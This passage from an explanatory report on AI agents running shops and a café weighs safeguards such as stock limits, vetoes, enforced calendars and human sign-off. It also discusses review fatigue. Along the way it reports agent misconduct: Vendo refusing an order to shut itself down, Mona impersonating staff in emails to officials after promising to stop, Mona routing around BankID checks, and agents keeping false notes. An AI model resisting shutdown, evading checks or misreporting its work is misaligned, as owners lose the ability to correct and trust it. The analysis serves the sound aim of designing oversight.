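It is harder to tell whether newer agents resist persuasion better. In the test before Fortune's June 2026 conference, the magazine's staff tried to make Vendo buy edible insects, firearms and marijuana, and one editor backed a request with a fake letter from a hotel. Vendo refused every request. But even the first Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items while it gave away discounts, so this test does not show how Vendo would have handled a false rule about prices. A customer told Axios he was trying to "gaslight" Luna, but it refused to bargain over a $75 hoodie or reveal the shop's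 margins. His attempt is a better comparison with the newsroom, though it covers only one customer's visit.

Refusing can be a fault as well. A Fortune staff member asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a person, and Vendo refused that too. The refusal may have been right if the staff member had no authority to give the order. An owner would need a way to shut the agent down and take back control without its agreement.

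There is very little evidence that newer models understand the physical world better. The first Claudius promised to deliver goods in person, and a year later Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers and Mona bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The simulations barely test this understanding, because their software keeps an exact count of the stock and rejects impossible actions. When Kimi K3 tried to send out products that the warehouse did not have, AutoVend immediately reported that they were missing, whereas at the café a barista has to notice the problem and explain it.

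Petersson accepts that physical work makes the agents' job harder, and told Lichtenberg that the simplest operations work best. He estimated that AI could run a vending machine business now, a company like Walmart in perhaps two years, and health care in perhaps five. The trials give some support to the first estimate but provide almost no evidence about the other two.

The café changed from a Google model to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 by June, and the new manager asked for stock counts much more often, which may be a real improvement. The café later ran out of food and lost most of its customers, but the season, the menu and the novelty of the place had also changed, so this is not strong evidence against the new model. Andon Labs could compare the models more fairly by giving both the café's records from the same week in April and asking each to place the orders, much as it replayed the dismissal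 at Andon Market with seven models.

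## Which safeguards fit which failures?

Ordinary businesses already have controls for most of Mona's faults, because human managers also forget orders, overspend and message staff at bad times. Shops keep stock records, company cards have limits, and a second person signs large contracts. Andon Labs could apply similar controls to Mona without waiting for a better language model.

A control can be an instruction that the model reads, or a rule in the software that carries out its tool calls. Instructions are easy to write and sometimes work. In the first trial of Project Vend, Anthropic told the agent Claudius that its shop could hold about 30 of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this." Claudius seems to have mostly obeyed, since Anthropic's complaints about that trial mainly concern prices and discounts. But tportal reports that Mona promised to stop writing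 to officials in employees' names and soon did it again. If the email software had filled in the sender's name itself, the second impersonation would have been much harder, even if Mona had forgotten the promise.

### What changed in Project Vend

The best evidence that such controls work is Project Vend's second phase, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a tool for setting reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also send customers payment links, so they could pay before it ordered their goods. It could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase.

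In the second phase, Claudius was also instructed to research prices and delivery times before answering product requests. In the first, it had answered at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic concludes that "bureaucracy matters" and counts this procedure among the most effective changes.

Adding a supervisor worked less well. Claudius's chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. After Seymour Cash started, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $4 drink costs the shop $1, while a refund costs it $4, so one extra refund can cancel out four avoided discounts. Anthropic published only these proportions, so the net effect is unknown.

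Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests but approved about eight times as many. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, and on some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of business. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money despite having Cash as chief executive. An agent that only made T-shirts and other merchandise was more useful, partly because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

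Because the model changed too, the results are better evidence for the whole package than for any single control. The table lists the controls that would suit Andon Café. "None" means neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic has published a test of the control.

| Control | Faults it fits | Main cost | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ledger | Repeat orders | Time spent counting | Project Vend, with other changes |
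| Minimum and maximum stock | Surplus gloves, empty counter | Some waste; a person must set the levels | The fixed rule in AutoVend's simulation |
| Spending limit | Very large purchases | Delays to legitimate orders | None |
| Barista's veto | Goods the kitchen cannot use | Baristas' time | None |
| Enforced calendar | Night messages, forgotten leave | Some messages arrive late | None |
| Human sign-off | False names, unfair dismissals | Reviewers' time | Purchases in Project Vend; one dismissal at Andon Market |
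| Person on call | Injuries, unsafe food | Pay for being available | None |

The fixed rule in AutoVend did well, but it replaced the language model altogether. Shi and colleagues did not report how a model would do if it had to stay within the rule's limits.

### One order for 3,000 gloves

Business Today reported on 29 April that 3,000 nitrile gloves had arrived in one delivery, so they probably came from a single order in the café's first weeks. Suppose the baristas use 20 gloves a day and have 200 left. These figures and the limits below are invented.

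The first control is a stock ledger, which records what the café has, what is on its way and how quickly it uses each item. To make sure Mona reads it, the ordering software can show the item's entry and require confirmation before sending an order. For the glove order, Mona would see that the café had a ten-day supply and was about to buy another 150 days' worth. Mona might still confirm the order, just as it bought canned tomatoes that did not suit the menu it had written.

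The ledger is a better remedy for repeat orders, such as the ten that Mona placed with one supplier in 48 hours. It would show what Mona had already ordered, and the software could combine each day's orders into one. The ten deliveries cost $106, so having two instead would have saved about $85.

The ledger has to be based on till records, suppliers' confirmations and the baristas' stock counts, because an agent's own notes may be false, as Vendo's were. The lifestyle magazine Resident reports that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although its shop sells no tea. Counting stock for 15 minutes a day would cost the café about 38 kronor a day, at the wage of 150 kronor an hour assumed earlier.

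A maximum stock level would stop the glove order. If the café may hold 30 days' supply, the limit is 600 gloves, and with 200 in stock Mona can order at most 400. The software would reject the order for 3,000 regardless of Mona's reasoning. But it has to convert packs into single gloves, because an order for three cases would otherwise look small. A new café also has no record of how many gloves it uses, so either a person has to set the first limits or the software has to allow only the smallest pack of any new item.

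A general spending limit probably would not stop the glove order. At the earlier guess of one krona each, the gloves would cost 3,000 kronor. The café sold about 3,140 kronor a day in its first two weeks, so if ingredients cost 30% of sales, it needed about 6,600 kronor of food and coffee a week. A limit that allowed a weekly order of that size would also allow the gloves. A separate, lower limit for disposables would work better.

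A barista with a veto would very likely stop the order if the approval request clearly said "3,000 gloves, 150 days' supply" instead of just giving a product code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents that work with users' files and finds that unclear approval requests contributed to 31 of them. Those requests showed the command the agent wanted to run but not what it would do to the files.

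A veto would also let the baristas block the order for eggs, which are unsuitable for a kitchen without a stove. A limit on quantity wouldn't reveal that. But a veto makes the baristas do part of the manager's job, and waiting for their answer could make the café miss the bakery's deadline, so routine bread orders should go through without their review.

### No order for buns

According to Kenh14, Mona stopped buying fresh food in the summer to eliminate waste. None of the controls in the glove example would prevent that decision. The ledger can be accurate, the stock stays below its maximum, Mona spends nothing, and there is no order for a barista to veto. Yet the decision could easily cost more than the 3,000 kronor spent on gloves. In the earlier invented example, a café without buns gave up 382 kronor a day, including lost coffee sales, so its losses would exceed that amount after eight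 days.

The restaurateur Artem Yatsenko's criticism shows how easy this failure is to overlook. InternetUA reports that he thinks Mona should have had limits, including on purchases, food costs, leftovers and storage time, but a café that buys no food meets all of these. He adds that any normal manager who saw low sales and growing stock would stop buying, yet Mona seems to have done much the same with the pastries. One of his rules, defining which decisions need a person's approval, could have helped if those decisions included dropping all fresh food.

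A minimum stock level is the simplest remedy. If the software ordered at least four buns a day, the café would risk 60 kronor a day at the invented price of 15 kronor each. Mona must not be able to lower the minimum, because it could set the level to zero for the same reason it stopped ordering. A person would have to review the level about once a month, in case customers really had stopped wanting buns.

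Recording lost sales would show Mona the demand that the sales record leaves out. Baristas could press a button on the till whenever a customer asked for something the café did not have. Five presses for one item in a week could send the decision about stocking it to a person. The count would be too low, because busy baristas forget and some customers leave without asking. It would also fall as local people learned that the café had no food, so it would have to trigger a review within weeks. AutoVend hid unmet demand from its agents, so it does not show how well an agent would use such a count.

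Mona can refuse the baristas' requests, as it did with the sandwich fridge, so they could also have authority to buy food themselves. If Andon Labs gave the baristas 200 kronor a day to spend at the bakery, they could buy 13 buns without asking Mona, and the café could waste no more than that amount each day.

Giving staff a small budget is probably the best of the three remedies, because a minimum for buns doesn't keep the café from running out of oat milk. Rubel Ali saw customers leave and knew what they had asked for. With a small budget, he could have tested within a few days whether they would buy food.

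### Leave, letters and emergencies

A software-enforced calendar would solve several of the baristas' complaints. When Mona approved a holiday, the software would record the dates and reject any rota that broke them. It could also block leave if nobody else could open the café. The calendar would protect an approved holiday whether Mona later forgot it or ignored it, as B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI* describes the problem.

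The same calendar could hold messages to staff until their next shift and allow deliveries only when somebody is at work. The Northern Voices gives the café's opening hours as 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., so the 5 a.m. delivery was due six hours before opening. But some messages cannot wait, such as a supplier's warning that it has delivered unsafe food.

Those messages should go to a named person on call, because a barista facing an emergency alone needs somebody to ring. That person needs the authority to close the café, throw food away and switch Mona off. The Andon Labs employee who lives nearby could do this if the company gave her that authority and paid her for the hours. A trial at one small café could not show whether having someone on call prevents injuries, because serious accidents are too rare.

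Human sign-off suits decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. Before approving a dismissal, the reviewer should check attendance in the till's login records, because the agent's summary may be incomplete. Sign-off protects workers from an agent that is too harsh, but it does little about an overly lenient agent, which may never propose a dismissal. At Andon Market, an automatic notice after the third unexcused late arrival would have dealt with the problem earlier and given the worker a fair warning.

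To check a permit application, the reviewer may need to visit the street. The email system could hold any message to a public authority until a person releases it. The first phase of Project Vend was stricter. According to Anthropic, Claudius's email tool could not send real emails.

An agent can avoid a check, as Mona did with BankID. According to tportal, Mona asked people for help with the business registration and tax filings, where BankID was unavoidable. For electricity and internet, it chose companies that did not ask for BankID. If Andon Labs required sign-off only for contracts with a formal signature, Mona might prefer suppliers that accept an email. The rule should cover every contract longer than a year, however Mona agrees to it.

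### The dispute about human oversight

Andon Labs' founders expect human review to break down as AI does more of the work, so they want agents that can be trusted without it. The cost of review supports their forecast. If Mona took one action affecting somebody outside the software in each of its 48 daily cycles, and a person spent a minute checking each action, review would take 48 minutes and cost 120 kronor a day. That is almost a third of what nine purchases would have brought in after ingredient costs in November. A company with 1,000 such agents would need 100 full-time reviewers. Competitors that skipped the checks would have lower costs, at least until something went badly wrong.

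Reviewers also get used to approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review computer code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more. The reviewers' comments suggested that they were checking less carefully, although approving more is reasonable if the agents have improved. Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

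This can make a useless check appear to work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can weaken long before a visible failure, and that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attackers to tire reviewers on purpose or give them harmless-looking summaries to approve.

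Critics such as Yatsenko argue that the café's problem was a goal without working limits. A maximum stock level would have blocked the glove order whatever its cause, and approval fatigue cannot weaken it because it needs no reviewer. Most of the controls on stock and working hours also work without a reviewer, so objections to human review are no reason to omit them.

Andon Labs could reply that nobody can write a limit for every mistake in advance. The decision to stop buying fresh food supports this, since it broke no obvious rule. An agent that understood why a café needs food on the counter would not need a minimum stock level.

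However, the company has not yet produced an agent that can be trusted in this way, and the argument about scale hardly applies to a café with ten sales a day. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson himself advises large companies to build a "shadow copy" and let an AI run it beside the real business. Andon Labs could have done the same with a café that had a human manager, and compared the agent's decisions with the manager's before letting the agent place real orders, such as the one for 3,000 gloves.

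Willison asks for a person to check only the actions that affect other people. Microsoft wants to narrow review further, and told a US government consultation that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, lets a person either approve an action or take over and change its details. At the café, reviewing five important decisions a week at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes, compared with more than five and a half hours for checking everything.

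Fewer requests should also make each one easier to take seriously. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers, auditing past decisions, and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from. Andon Labs could also occasionally add an obviously bad order to the queue to see whether the reviewer stops it, as airport scanners test security staff with fake images of weapons.

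Selective review still depends on someone choosing which decisions need review. If Mona had chosen, it would probably have flagged a large payment but not the decision to stop offering fresh food, because cutting waste looked safe. Andon Labs would have to list the decisions itself and let the baristas add to the list when they saw customers leaving.
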